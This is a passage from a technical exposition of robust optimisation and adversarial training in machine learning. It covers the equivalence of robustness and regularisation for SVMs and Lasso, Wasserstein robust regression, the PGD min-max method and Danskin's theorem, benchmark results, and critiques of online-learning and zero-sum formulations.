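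$$\max_{\sum_i\|\delta_i\|\le c}\ \sum_{i=1}^{m}\max\big(0,\,1-y_i(w^\top(x_i-\delta_i)+b)\big)=\sum_{i=1}^{m}\max\big(0,\,1-y_i(w^\top x_i+b)\big)+c\,\|w\|_*.$$

The proof first bounds the rise in total loss, then shows that the opponent can reach the bound. Moving point $i$ by a distance $\|\delta_i\|$ lowers its margin by at most $\|\delta_i\|\,\|w\|_*$, and the hinge loss never rises faster than the margin falls, so the total loss can rise by at most $c\|w\|_*$. If the data are nonseparable, every hyperplane misclassifies at least one point, and that point's loss is already positive. Using the whole budget to move it in the worst direction raises its loss by exactly $c\|w\|_*$.

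If every margin is instead at least $1+c\|w\|_*$, the worst-case loss is zero but the penalised loss is $c\|w\|_*$, so the formula gives only an upper bound. Separable data are common with kernel methods, which map the inputs into a space with many more dimensions and look for a hyperplane there. With the popular Gaussian kernel, the mapped points are always separable. Xu and colleagues acknowledge that their equality may then become an upper bound. Their opponent also moves the points in the mapped space rather than the original one, although they show that for most kernels a small change to an input produces only a small change in the mapped space.

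A budget for each point gives a different result. If the opponent may move every point by up to $\varepsilon$, the worst-case loss is

$$\sum_{i=1}^{m}\max\big(0,\,1-y_i(w^\top x_i+b)+\varepsilon\|w\|_*\big).$$

The penalty is now inside the hinge loss, so it applies in full to each point with a margin below 1 and not at all to points far on the correct side. For example, suppose three training points have margins of −0.5, 0.8 and 3, and the weights have a dual norm of 1.

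| Opponent's budget | Hinge losses | Total |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1.5, 0.2, 0 | 1.7 |
| 0.6 shared among the points | 2.1, 0.2, 0 | 2.3 |
| 0.2 for each point | 1.7, 0.4, 0 | 2.1 |
| 0.6 for each point | 2.1, 0.8, 0 | 2.9 |

The shared budget adds exactly 0.6, which matches the theorem. Splitting it equally adds only 0.4, because the third point's allowance has no effect. For per-point budgets to cover everything the shared budget permits, each point must get the full 0.6, which allows a total movement of 1.8.

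Xu and colleagues see this as a fault of per-point budgets. The smallest per-point set that contains theirs allows a total movement of $mc$, which grows with the number of samples and makes the classifier much too cautious. They also cite experiments in which an ordinary regularised classifier often beat one with per-point robustness when the disturbance was neutral noise. Their argument is good for measurement errors, which rarely all go in the worst direction together, but weaker for attackers, since each of a thousand spammers can use the full budget on their own message. Xu and colleagues mention spammers among their reasons for studying the problem, but the budget that reproduces the standard support vector machine suits noise better.

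They used the equivalence to explain why support vector machines work on new data. Suppose nobody tampers with the data, and the training and test points come from the same distribution on a bounded region. If the region is divided into small cells, then with enough data each cell contains nearly equal shares of the training and test points, so almost every test point can be paired with a nearby training point of the same label. The test set is then a slightly disturbed copy of the training set, and the theorem bounds its loss by the training loss plus a multiple of $\|w\|$. The unpaired share shrinks to zero as the samples grow. However, the number of cells grows exponentially with the number of features, so the argument offers little reassurance at realistic sample sizes.

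Xu and colleagues note that Bertsimas and Fertis independently observed the linear case of the theorem in 2008. Two groups had also arrived independently at the robust counterpart a decade earlier.

### Lasso

Lasso is least-squares regression with a penalty on the sum of the absolute weights. Statisticians value it because it sets many weights to exactly zero and so selects features. Xu, Caramanis and Mannor (2008), in *Robust Regression and Lasso*, derived it from a robust problem as well. Let $X$ be the data matrix, with one row for each sample and one column for each feature, let $y$ now be the vector of outputs and $\beta$ the vector of weights. The opponent may shift column $j$ by any vector $\delta_j$ of length at most $c_j$, so the errors in each feature have their own limit across the whole dataset. Then

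$$\max_{\|\delta_j\|_2\le c_j}\big\|y-(X+\Delta)\beta\big\|_2=\|y-X\beta\|_2+\sum_j c_j|\beta_j|,$$

where $\Delta$ is the matrix with columns $\delta_j$.

Shifting column $j$ by $\delta_j$ changes the residual vector by $-\beta_j\delta_j$, which has length at most $c_j|\beta_j|$. The residual vector therefore lengthens by at most the sum of these terms. It lengthens by the full sum when every shift has its maximum length, is parallel to the original residuals, and has the sign that makes them larger. The formula uses the unsquared length of the residual vector, but the squared version has the same solutions once the penalty is adjusted. The unsquared version with equal $c_j$ is now called square-root Lasso.

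El Ghaoui and Lebret's 1997 result had the same form but a different uncertainty set. They limited the overall size of the error matrix, which gives a penalty on the length of $\beta$ and no zero weights. Limiting each column separately gives a penalty on the sum of absolute weights. Xu and colleagues showed more generally that a joint limit on the sizes of the column errors, measured in some norm, produces a penalty in the dual norm. The robust view also explains why some weights are zero, because when the permitted errors are large enough to hide a feature's relation to the output, a weight of zero minimises the worst-case loss.

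One objection to this generality is that if any norm penalty comes from some uncertainty set, a suitable choice of set can justify any penalty after the fact. *Characterization of the equivalence of robustification and regularization* (2014) addresses this by showing that the uncertainty set for Lasso can also be derived from a penalty on the number of nonzero weights. This gives a reason for choosing that set, but the reason is a preference for few features rather than anything known about errors in the data. The equivalence is more persuasive when someone can estimate the errors first. Xu and colleagues suggest choosing the column limits from known means and variances of the noise, and their paper on support vector machines suggests splitting the training data in two and treating one half as a disturbed copy of the other.

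Optimisation researchers took up these results quickly. The survey *Theory and Applications of Robust Optimization* (2010) describes regularised support vector machines as having a "hidden robustness property" and presents sparsity as a consequence of robustness. The Lasso equivalence now appears in the textbook *A First Course in Sparse Optimization* (2026).

### Adversarial linear regression

The 2008 papers put errors into a training set. Adversarial training puts a separate attack on each input, and for linear regression its inner problem has an exact solution. Let $r_i=y_i-x_i^\top\beta$ be the residual at point $i$. If the opponent changes the input by $\Delta x_i$, with $\|\Delta x_i\|\le\delta$, the residual becomes $r_i-\Delta x_i^\top\beta$. The product $\Delta x_i^\top\beta$ can take any value between $-\delta\|\beta\|_*$ and $\delta\|\beta\|_*$, so the opponent picks the end of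 this range that pushes the residual away from zero. The largest squared error is

$$\max_{\|\Delta x_i\|\le\delta}\big(y_i-(x_i+\Delta x_i)^\top\beta\big)^2=\big(|r_i|+\delta\|\beta\|_*\big)^2.$$

The absolute value is essential. In *Robust optimization for adversarial learning with finite sample complexity guarantees*, Bertolace, Gatsis and Margellos (2024) give a version that always adds $\delta\|\beta\|_*$ to the prediction, which is the worst case only when the prediction is already too high.

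Averaging over the $n$ points and multiplying out gives

$$R_{\text{adv}}(\beta;\delta)=\frac1n\sum_i r_i^2+2\delta\|\beta\|_*\cdot\frac1n\sum_i|r_i|+\delta^2\|\beta\|_*^2.$$

The first term is the standard risk. The other two penalise the weights, and the middle one is multiplied by the average size of the residuals. Lasso's penalty is instead a fixed multiple of $\|\beta\|_1$, and ridge regression's is a fixed multiple of $\|\beta\|_2^2$.

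*Regularization properties of adversarially-trained linear regression* (Ribeiro, Bach and colleagues, 2023) compares adversarial training with Lasso and ridge regression. Using ten measurements from each of 442 diabetes patients, it traces how the weights change as the budget or penalty increases. When the opponent could change every measurement by up to $\delta$, the weights were almost indistinguishable from Lasso's. When the limit applied to the length of the change, they resembled those of ridge regression, except that a large enough budget set all the weights to exactly zero. The paper also proves that the solutions can coincide with those of Lasso and ridge regression if there are more samples than features, the features are distributed symmetrically around zero and the budget is chosen to match.

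The all-zero solution is optimal exactly when

$$\delta\ \ge\ \frac{\|X^\top y\|}{\|y\|_1}.$$

When the budget limits the change to each feature, the numerator is the strongest association between any feature and the output. An opponent who shifts that feature by $\delta$, in a direction that depends on the sign of each output, can reduce the association by up to $\delta\|y\|_1$. At the threshold, the opponent can cancel every association in the data, so the safest choice is a model that ignores its inputs.

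If there are more features than samples, many weight vectors usually fit the training data perfectly. Ribeiro and colleagues proved that for every budget up to a positive threshold, adversarial training yields the perfect fit with the smallest dual norm. In lasso and ridge regression, by contrast, even a tiny penalty normally leaves some error on the training data. Adversarial training keeps the perfect fit because allowing small residuals near it raises the loss by an amount proportional to $\delta$, through the middle term of the expanded formula, while the resulting reduction in the weights lowers the loss by an amount proportional to $\delta^2$. When $\delta$ is small enough, the increase is always larger than the decrease.

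This partly explains why models that fit their training data perfectly can still withstand attacks. In Ribeiro and colleagues' simulations with 60 samples, the threshold rose with the number of features, so the same solution protected against larger attacks. The protection depends on matching the norm to the attack. If training finds the perfect fit with the shortest weight vector but the attacker can change every feature, the upper bound on the damage grows with the square root of the number of features.

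### One budget shared among the data points

Adversarial regression gives each point its own budget, and square-root Lasso comes from errors in whole columns. Stefansson and colleagues proved in September 2026 that both minimise a robust risk over a Wasserstein ball of radius $\delta$, with an opponent who may not change the outputs. For every order $p$ from 2 to infinity, the robust risk is

$$\max_{t_i\ge0}\ \frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n\big(|r_i|+t_i\|\beta\|_*\big)^2,$$

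where the budgets $t_i$ share the limit described earlier: their average, taken at order $p$, may not exceed $\delta$. At order infinity, each $t_i$ may be as large as $\delta$, and the formula becomes the adversarial risk. At order 2, the best strategy is to make each $t_i$ proportional to the residual $|r_i|$, by the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, and the robust risk becomes

$$\Big(\sqrt{\tfrac1n\textstyle\sum_i r_i^2}+\delta\|\beta\|_*\Big)^2.$$

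This is the square of the square-root Lasso objective when distance is the largest change to any feature. Stefansson and colleagues acknowledge that other researchers had already proved the results for orders 2 and infinity. They add the exact formula for every order in between.

Suppose two data points have residuals of 1 and 3, and $\delta\|\beta\|_*=1$. The standard risk is $(1+9)/2=5$. With a separate budget for each point, the opponent raises both residuals by 1, and the adversarial risk is $(4+16)/2=10$. At order 2, the robust risk is $(\sqrt5+1)^2$, or about 10.47, because the opponent can shift some of the budget from the point with the small residual to the point with the large one, where the squared error rises faster.

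| Opponent | Increase in the residual of 1 | Increase in the residual of 3 | Average loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0 | 5 |
| Wasserstein, order 2 (square-root Lasso) | 0.45 | 1.34 | 10.47 |
| Wasserstein, order 3 | 0.75 | 1.16 | 10.20 |
| Wasserstein, order 6 | 0.91 | 1.06 | 10.07 |
| Wasserstein, order infinity (adversarial regression) | 1 | 1 | 10 |

Subtracting the two formulas shows that the order-2 robust risk exceeds the order-infinity (adversarial) risk by $2\delta\|\beta\|_*$ times the difference between the root mean square residual and the mean absolute residual. Here that is $2\times(2.24-2)$. The gap is zero when all residuals are the same size and can be large when a few are much larger than the rest, so the choice between the two risks matters most for data with outliers. For example, with $\delta\|\beta\|_*=1$ and 100 points, one with a residual of 10 and the rest with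 zero, the standard risk is 1, the adversarial risk is 2.2 and the order-2 robust risk is 4.

The gap also depends on the loss. With absolute error in place of squared error, the two-point example has a standard risk of 2, and each of these opponents raises it to 3, because one unit of movement adds the same loss wherever the opponent applies it. *Characterization of the equivalence of robustification and regularization* includes this kind of case, in which separate limits on the rows of the data matrix produce an ordinary norm penalty. With squared error, the opponent adds more loss by concentrating movement on the worst-fitted points, even though squared error has no flat part like that of the hinge loss.

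The proof shows why an opponent gains so little here by choosing distributions. The opponent can split a data point and move the pieces different distances. The transport cost of a move depends only on its distance $t$, and the best direction is already known, so the opponent only has to choose $t$ for each piece. In terms of the cost $\nu=t^p$, the loss is $(|r_i|+\nu^{1/p}\|\beta\|_*)^2$, which is concave in $\nu$ when $p$ is at least 2. By concavity, moving the whole point at the average cost of its pieces produces at least as large a loss as moving the pieces separately. The opponent therefore has no reason to split points, and choosing a distribution reduces to choosing one move for each sample.

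In Xu and colleagues' proof for the column errors of 2008, the worst shift of every column is parallel to the residual vector, so it moves each sample in proportion to its residual. The order-2 opponent divides its budget among the samples in the same way. If $c_j=\sqrt n\,\delta$ for every column, the two problems have the same worst case, even though their uncertainty sets differ.

### Setting the radius without knowing the noise

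An analyst who uses any of these methods has to choose $\delta$. Suppose the outputs follow a true linear rule with weights $\beta^*$ plus random noise, and the error of a fit is the average squared difference between its predictions and the true rule's on the training inputs. If the penalty is too weak, the fit follows chance associations between the noise and the features. The standard guarantees for Lasso require a penalty proportional to the standard deviation of the noise, which the analyst usually does not know.

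For Wasserstein regression of order $p$, Stefansson and colleagues need only

$$\delta\ >\ \frac{2\,\|X^\top e\|}{n^{1/p}\,\|e\|_q},\qquad \frac1p+\frac1q=1,$$

where $e$ is the vector of noise values. The numerator measures how closely the noise happens to line up with the features. Doubling the noise doubles both the numerator and the denominator, so the required radius stays the same. The expanded adversarial loss shows the mechanism: its middle penalty is multiplied by the average residual, so noisier data automatically get a stronger penalty.

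With normally distributed noise and feature values between −1 and 1, a radius proportional to $\sqrt{\log(d/\gamma)/n}$ is enough, where $d$ is the number of features, $n$ is the number of samples, and the guarantee fails with probability at most $4\gamma$. For 10 features, 1,000 samples and $\gamma=0.01$, this gives a radius of about 0.3 if distance is the largest change to any feature. The radius doesn't depend on the standard deviation of the noise, although the prediction error still increases with it.

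With this choice, the error falls at least as fast as $1/\sqrt n$ as the sample grows. It falls as fast as $1/n$ if distance is measured by the largest change to any feature, only some of the true weights are nonzero, and the features are not so strongly correlated that different sets of weights give nearly the same predictions. Similar rates were already known for square-root Lasso and adversarial regression, and the theorem extends them to every order in between. In simulations at orders 2, 3, 6 and infinity, the error followed the predicted rates, and with strongly correlated features it fell only at the slower rate.

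Neither rate depends on the order $p$. Stefansson and colleagues say they would like to find cases in which the choice of $p$ changes the error significantly. Such cases could exist, because they proved only upper bounds. On present evidence, someone fitting a linear regression loses little by choosing one opponent over the other. The algorithms also overlap, since the faster of Stefansson and colleagues' two solvers adapts a method from earlier work on adversarial linear training. It repeatedly solves weighted ridge regressions, and its speed advantage over the other solver was largest at orders 2 and infinity.

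### What goes wrong in a deep network

Linear models are also vulnerable to adversarial examples. With 1,000 features and a weight of 0.01 on each, increasing every feature by 0.1 raises the output by 1. Ribeiro and colleagues cite such models as a counterexample to the idea that neural networks are vulnerable because they are nonlinear. Linearity does make the worst attack easier to find.

In a linear model, a given change to the input has the same effect at every point, so the worst direction is the same everywhere, up to its sign. The output changes at a constant rate however far the opponent moves the input in that direction. The dual norm of the weights therefore gives the largest possible change in output per unit of input change, at every point. This norm is convex in the weights, so once it replaces the inner maximum, a solver can find the best model exactly.

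A neural network is nonlinear, so the worst direction at one image may be harmless at another, and the effect of a change need not be proportional to its size. The opponent's problem has no known closed form in general, and the training problem is not convex even without an opponent. The network's Lipschitz constant still gives a bound on the damage, but the damage may not reach that bound at any data point. The product of the layers' constants, which Szegedy and colleagues used as an upper limit, can be looser still. For example, a network whose first layer computes two copies of $\max(0,x)$ and whose second layer subtracts one from the other always outputs zero, so no attack can change its output. Each layer has a Lipschitz constant of $\sqrt2$, however, so their product is 2, and a penalty based on that product would penalise the network for a sensitivity it doesn't have.

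Bertolace and colleagues accept some of this slack to keep the programme convex for nonlinear classifiers. They replace the set of inputs within distance $\xi$ of a point with the set of inputs whose score differs from the point's score by at most $B\xi$, where $B$ is the classifier's Lipschitz constant. The new set contains the old one, so protecting against the new set is sufficient, but it may also contain inputs that an attacker with budget $\xi$ could not produce.

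The shape of the uncertainty set can cause difficulty even when the model is linear. In *Risk Analysis and Design Against Adversarial Actions*, Campi, Carè and colleagues (2025) allow attacks from a region of any shape, so there may be no dual norm to replace the infinitely many constraints of the robust counterpart. They instead train on a finite number of altered copies of each data point, then use a separate statistical argument to bound the trained model's probability of error over the whole region, without solving the robust counterpart.

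## Adversarial training as a min-max problem

For a neural network, no formula like the dual norm gives the worst change to an input. Researchers can still write down the robust problem and use an approximate search where the formula would go. Shaham, Yamada and Negahban (2015), in *Understanding Adversarial Training*, did this deliberately. They drew an uncertainty set around every training input and proposed to solve

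$$\min_\theta\ \sum_{i=1}^{n}\ \max_{x_i'\in\,\mathcal U_i}\ \ell\big(\theta;(x_i',y_i)\big),$$

where $\mathcal U_i$ contains the permitted versions of input $x_i$. They cite the textbook *Robust Optimization* by Ben-Tal, El Ghaoui and Nemirovski, as well as Xu and colleagues' theorems on Lasso and support vector machines, and they expected their own method to act as a form of regularisation too.

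Each change in this formula affects only one term of the sum, so maximising each term separately and adding the results gives the same value as maximising the whole sum over all the changes together. Minimising adversarial risk on a finite training set therefore means solving a robust counterpart in the sense of Ben-Tal and Nemirovski. The counterpart's uncertainty set contains every combination of permitted inputs.

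Finding the worst input exactly is intractable in general, so Shaham and colleagues approximated the loss near each point by a linear function:

$$\ell\big(\theta;(x_i+\Delta,y_i)\big)\approx\ell\big(\theta;(x_i,y_i)\big)+g_i^\top\Delta,$$

where $g_i$ is the gradient of the loss with respect to the input. The calculation for linear models now works at each point, with $g_i$ in place of the weights. Under a per-pixel limit, the opponent moves every pixel by the full amount in the direction of its gradient's sign. Under a limit on the sum of the changes, it alters only one pixel, and in the experiments this was sometimes enough to make a network misread a digit.

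Ian Goodfellow and colleagues had already proposed the sign rule as the "fast gradient sign method" in December 2014, and trained networks on a mixture of ordinary and altered images. In November 2015, Shaham and colleagues showed that this training was a rough way of solving a robust optimisation problem, and Ruitong Huang and colleagues studied a similar min-max problem.

Shaham and colleagues tested the method on MNIST (handwritten digits) and CIFAR-10 (small colour photographs in ten classes). They made 1,203 altered digits that a standard network misclassified. After retraining with a per-pixel limit, the network classified 79.96% of them correctly, and its accuracy on ordinary test digits rose from 99.09% to 99.33%. On CIFAR-10, it classified 65.01% of 1,712 altered images correctly, and ordinary accuracy rose from 90.79% to 91.36%.

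These tests were weak because the altered images were aimed at the old network, and when Shaham and colleagues attacked the retrained networks directly, they used only the one-step sign rule. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, noticed a reported accuracy of 70% when each pixel could change by 0.7 on a scale from 0 to 1. An opponent who may change pixels by more than 0.5 can turn every image into the same uniform grey, which leaves any classifier guessing, so the 70% accuracy showed that the attack was poor.

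### One training step

Mądry and colleagues gave the min-max problem the form that most later work uses:

$$\min_\theta\ \mathbb E_{(x,y)\sim P}\Big[\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty\le\varepsilon}\ell\big(\theta;(x+\delta,y)\big)\Big].$$

The objective is the adversarial risk, with distance measured as the largest change to any single pixel. Mądry and colleagues traced the formulation to Wald and to robust optimisation. They pointed out that attacking a network is the inner maximisation and training one is the outer minimisation, so a single formula covers attacks and defences. If the objective is close to zero, almost no permitted attack can succeed, even one that nobody has invented yet.

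The loss is usually the cross-entropy, which is minus the logarithm of the probability that the network gives to the right label. One training step then goes as follows:

1. Draw a batch of training images, and start a search at a random point within $\varepsilon$ of each image.
2. Keep the weights fixed and change the images to raise the loss. In each round, move every pixel by $\alpha$ in the direction of its gradient's sign, then bring any pixel that has moved more than $\varepsilon$ back to the nearest permitted value:
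$$x^{t+1}=\Pi\Big(x^t+\alpha\,\operatorname{sgn}\nabla_x\ell\big(\theta;(x^t,y)\big)\Big).$$
3. After a fixed number of rounds, keep the altered images fixed and change the weights to lower the loss on them:
$$\theta\leftarrow\theta-\eta\,\nabla_\theta\,\ell\big(\theta;(x+\hat\delta,y)\big),$$
where $\hat\delta$ is the change that the search found and $\eta$ is the step size.

The search in the second step is projected gradient ascent, although most papers call it projected gradient descent, or PGD. Biggio and colleagues had attacked classifiers with the same kind of search in 2013. For CIFAR-10, Mądry and colleagues set $\varepsilon$ to 8 on the usual pixel scale of 0 to 255 and ran seven rounds with steps of 2. Each round requires its own gradient, so a training step takes about eight times as much computation as an ordinary one.

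The loss is not concave in the input, so the search may stop at a local maximum far below the highest loss. To see how much this matters, Mądry and colleagues ran the search from 100,000 random starting points for each of several test images. The end points lay about as far apart as random points in the permitted region, yet their losses were close together, with no extreme outliers. They therefore conjectured that no attack relying on gradients alone would do much better than PGD. They compared an attacker limited to gradients to the attacker in cryptography, who also has limited computing power.

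They acknowledged that isolated points with a much higher loss might exist. The opponent in their experiments is weaker than the one in their formula because it can use only the inputs that a gradient search finds.

### Danskin's theorem

The third step differentiates the loss as though the altered image were fixed, even though the worst image changes with the weights. A theorem published by John Danskin in 1967 can justify this. Let

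$$\phi(\theta)=\max_{\delta\in S}g(\theta,\delta),$$

where $S$ is compact and $g$ has a gradient in $\theta$ that is continuous in both arguments. Then the slope of $\phi$ in any direction $h$ is

$$\phi'(\theta;h)=\max_{\delta\in S^*(\theta)}h^\top\nabla_\theta g(\theta,\delta),$$

where $S^*(\theta)$ is the set of all the maximisers at $\theta$. If there is only one maximiser $\delta^*$, then $\nabla\phi(\theta)=\nabla_\theta g(\theta,\delta^*)$, which is the gradient that the training step uses. A tiny change in the weights also moves the worst input, but the loss is already at its maximum over the inputs, so to first order this movement adds nothing.

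The theorem requires a true maximiser, but PGD generally finds only an approximate one. *Adversarial Robustness Against the Union of Multiple Perturbation Models* (2019) acknowledges that the theorem "does not strictly apply" for this reason. With a hinge loss, for example, the search may end on a flat region where the loss and its gradient are both zero. The weights then don't change, even if another permitted input has a large loss. *Optimization and Optimizers for Adversarial Robustness* (2023) also warns that a wrongly chosen point can give a zero direction, so gradient descent cannot proceed.

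Mądry and colleagues reply that the theorem still holds on a smaller region $S'$ where the local maximum is the highest point. The training step then makes progress against an opponent confined to $S'$. This explains why training helps against the attack the search found, but gives no assurance about the rest of $S$. They also note that their networks' gradients are discontinuous at certain points, which violates the smoothness assumption, but expect training never to land exactly on such a point.

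Even when the search succeeds, a step against the gradient at one maximiser may not lower $\phi$. Mądry and colleagues derived a corollary that such a step lowers $\phi$ whenever the gradient is not zero, but *Finding Actual Descent Directions For Adversarial Training* (Latorre, Krawczuk and colleagues, 2023) disproved it with a counterexample in which the loss rises whatever the step size. Mądry and colleagues' proof shows that $\phi$ rises in the direction of the gradient, but this doesn't imply that $\phi$ falls in the opposite direction when several inputs are tied for worst.

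Suppose a model has two weights and two worst inputs, whose losses are $5+\theta_1+2\theta_2$ and $5+\theta_1-2\theta_2$. At $\theta=(0,0)$ both losses are 5. The gradient of the first is $(1,2)$, and a step of 0.1 times this gradient, taken against it, leads to $(-0.1,-0.2)$. The first loss falls to 4.5, but the second rises to 5.3, so the worst loss rises. The average of the two gradients is $(1,0)$, and a step of 0.1 against it lowers both losses to 4.9. Latorre and colleagues' remedy uses this idea by finding several adversarial examples for each input and looking for the best combination of their gradients, as *Extreme Miscalibration and the Illusion of Adversarial Robustness* (2024) explains.

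Exact ties are probably rare, but near-ties cause the same problem unless the step is tiny, and Mądry and colleagues found many separate maxima with almost equal losses. Even so, Latorre and colleagues admit that ordinary PGD training still works better than their method on networks with ReLU units and batch normalisation, both very common, and that current theory cannot explain why.

Ties between maximisers would be harmless if the loss were convex in the parameters. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (2019) states the version of Danskin's theorem for this case, in which the gradient at any maximiser is a subgradient of $\phi$ (the slope of a flat surface that touches the function and never rises above it). A step against a subgradient can still increase $\phi$, but a small enough step brings the parameters closer to the minimum. This guarantee does not extend to neural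 networks, because their loss is not convex in the parameters.

### Results in 2017 and now

On MNIST, Mądry and colleagues allowed each pixel to change by up to 0.3 on a scale from 0 to 1. A standard network's accuracy fell from 99.2% to 6.4% under the one-step sign attack. The adversarially trained network scored 98.8% on ordinary digits and 93.2% against 40 rounds of PGD, but 89.3% against 100 rounds with 20 random starts for each digit. A longer search can only lower the accuracy under attack, so each measured value is an upper limit on the accuracy against the worst permitted attack.

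CIFAR-10 was much harder. The figures below are for the larger of the study's two networks, with changes of up to 8 out of 255.

| Training method (2017) | Ordinary images | One-step attack | PGD, 20 rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 95.2% | 32.7% | 3.5% |
| One-step attack | 90.3% | 95.1% | 0.0% |
| PGD, 7 rounds | 87.3% | 56.1% | 45.8% |

One-step training produced a network that did better on attacked images than on ordinary ones but failed completely against an attack that searched for longer. Mądry and colleagues explain that the one-step attack produces so narrow a range of changes that the network can overfit to them. Anyone who tested this network only with the attack used in training would have thought it nearly perfect. PGD training gave real protection but lowered accuracy on ordinary images by about eight points, whereas Shaham and colleagues' weaker training had slightly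 improved it.

Network size also affected adversarial training. On MNIST, small networks that could learn the ordinary task gave the same answer for every image when trained against PGD. A larger network unexpectedly learned to compare pixels with a threshold, so small changes to dark pixels had no effect. It did this with only three of the 32 filters in its first layer, each with a single nonzero weight. Mądry and colleagues tried to build such features into a network by hand, but it misclassified every test image under PGD attack.

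RobustBench, a public leaderboard for defences, uses the same limit of 8 out of 255 for CIFAR-10. Its main test is AutoAttack, a fixed combination of four attacks. In April 2026 the leaderboard listed Mądry and colleagues' method at 44.04% accuracy under attack. The top entry, from the 2024 paper *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, reached 73.71% under attack and 93.68% on ordinary images. It used a much larger network and 300 million additional synthetic images.

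More data and larger networks account for part of the improvement since 2017. One method from 2023 scored 67.31% with 20 million synthetic images, and 70.69% with 50 million and a larger network. Even in a task with only ten classes, the best result still leaves more than a quarter of the images open to attack.

The leaderboard also shows that a failed attack is weak evidence of robustness. Four defences from 2019 and 2020 score below 2% on it. The second-ranked entry had an accuracy of 75.28% under AutoAttack, but only 73.10% under a more specialised attack. Only a certified bound, which the next section covers, can guarantee that no stronger attack will lower a result further.

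### What deep learning borrowed

Deep learning took the min-max objective of adversarial training from robust optimisation, along with the idea of an uncertainty set around the data. Projected gradient methods and Danskin's theorem also came from optimisation. Mądry, Belyaeva and colleagues remark in their 2018 lecture notes, *Adversarial Examples and Misclassification Attacks*, that robust optimisation is often called adversarial training in deep learning.

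Adversarial training lacks the convexity of Ben-Tal and Nemirovski's problems, so it also lacks their exact reformulation and guarantee. Without an equivalent problem that removes the inner maximisation, it has to search for bad inputs again at every step.

*A Fast Saddle-Point Dynamical System Approach to Robust Deep Learning* (2019) complained that researchers had not sufficiently explored robust optimisation ideas for robust learning. Most of those ideas depend on convexity, which probably explains much of this neglect. Shaham and colleagues did mention a newer line of work that seemed closer to their needs. In 2015 Ben-Tal, Elad Hazan, Tomer Koren and Shie Mannor had proposed solving a robust problem by repeatedly solving its ordinary version with changing data.

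### An opponent who sees the random draw

One of the methods in that 2015 paper was wrong. In *Adversaries in Online Learning Revisited* (2017, revised 2021), Pokutta and Xu treat robust optimisation and adversarial training as equivalent problems and criticise a way of solving both. Huan Xu had earlier proved the support vector machine theorem with Constantine Caramanis and Mannor.

The method comes from online learning, in which a learner makes a series of decisions, each before seeing the input it will face. The learner's regret is its total loss minus the total loss of the best single decision in hindsight. Good algorithms drive the average regret towards zero even when an opponent chooses the inputs. To solve a robust problem, one player uses such an algorithm to choose a series of data values $u_1,u_2,\dots$, and a second player answers each $u_t$ with the best decision $x_t$ for it.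 The average of the decisions is supposed to be nearly robust. The method is attractive because the second player solves only ordinary problems, for which good software may already exist.

Some online learning algorithms choose at random as protection against an opponent. A person who plays rock, paper, scissors at random breaks even on average, but not against someone who sees their hand before replying. The second player in the robust method has this advantage, because $x_t$ is the best response to the actual $u_t$. Pokutta and Xu call such an opponent anticipatory and point out that the usual proofs for randomised algorithms assume an opponent who knows only the earlier draws.

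In their two-dimensional counterexample, the decision $x$ may be any point in the triangle with corners $(0,1)$, $(-2,-1)$ and $(0,0)$, and the data $u$ any point in the triangle with corners $(1,1)$, $(-1,-1)$ and $(2,1)$. The decision must satisfy $u^\top x\ge1$ for every $u$. This is impossible because $(1,1)^\top x$ and $(-1,-1)^\top x$ sum to zero, so they can't both be at least 1.

The algorithm, Follow the Perturbed Leader, adds random noise to the past results and then makes the choice that looks best. In this problem it always picks a corner, and the second player can reach at least 1 against any single corner by answering with $(0,1)$ or $(-2,-1)$. The 2015 theorem then implies that the average decision is nearly robust. But that average lies on the line between $(0,1)$ and $(-2,-1)$, where the worst value of $u^\top x$ is at most −0.2, while the decision $(0,0)$ guarantees 0, and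 running the algorithm for longer does not close this gap.

The other method of Ben-Tal and colleagues, based on online gradient descent, remains valid because it involves no random draw. An opponent who replies after seeing the choice learns nothing that it couldn't have predicted. Pokutta and Xu also offer a fix for randomised algorithms, which they call imaginary play. Both players use a learning algorithm and respond only to earlier rounds, so neither sees the other's current draw. Alternatively, one player may still give the best answer to the other's current choice, provided that the other uses an algorithm that works even when its choices are anticipated.

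The attacker in adversarial training also anticipates the learner, since it sees the current weights before searching for bad inputs. But Mądry and colleagues' procedure updates the weights by gradient descent, which belongs to the safe group, so the counterexample doesn't show that the procedure fails. It does limit what anyone can prove by calling the procedure a game and citing a theorem from online learning. Even for gradient descent, the standard regret bound assumes a convex loss, so it gives no guarantee for a deep network.

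### When attacker and defender need different losses

Robey, Latorre and colleagues (2023), in *Adversarial Training Should Be Cast as a Non-Zero-Sum Game*, object to the choice of loss. Users of a classifier care about its error rate, but the error on each example is either 0 or 1, so its gradient is zero wherever it is defined and can't guide training. Ordinary training therefore minimises a surrogate loss such as the cross-entropy, which, suitably scaled, is an upper bound on the error. Minimising this bound is a sensible way for the defender to reduce the error, but an attacker who maximises it may not cause a misclassification, because the bound can rise while the error stays at zero.

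For example, suppose there are ten classes and the attacker can choose between two perturbations. The first lowers the probability of the right class to 0.11 and leaves every other class at 0.10 or less, so the model's prediction is still right even though the cross-entropy is 2.21. The second gives the right class 0.49 and one wrong class 0.51, which makes the prediction wrong with a cross-entropy of only 0.71. An attacker who maximises cross-entropy picks the first perturbation and misses the successful attack.

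Robey and colleagues instead let the attacker maximise the margin by which a wrong class beats the right one,

$$\max_{j\ne y}\ \max_{\|\delta\|\le\varepsilon}\ \big(f_j(x+\delta)-f_y(x+\delta)\big),$$

where $f_j$ is the network's score for class $j$. If the maximum is positive, the attack succeeds, and if it is negative, no permitted attack can. The margin changes smoothly enough for a gradient search, so the attacker runs one search for each wrong class and keeps the best result. The defender still minimises cross-entropy on the resulting inputs. The two players now have different objectives, so one player's gain no longer equals the other's loss and the game is not zero-sum. *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025), Robey's thesis, repeats the argument.

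If the highest cross-entropy over all permitted changes is below $\log 2$, or about 0.69, the right class always has a probability above one half, so no attack can succeed. Robey and colleagues therefore go too far in claiming that the usual approach "voids all guarantees" on robustness. In the example, training would first lower the loss on the harmless option, but it could not bring the maximum below 0.69 without also fixing the harmful one. Their objection does apply to networks whose worst-case loss remains high on many images, as it does on CIFAR-10. The new formulation does not restore a full guarantee either, because the margin of a deep network is not concave in the input, so the search may again miss its maximum.

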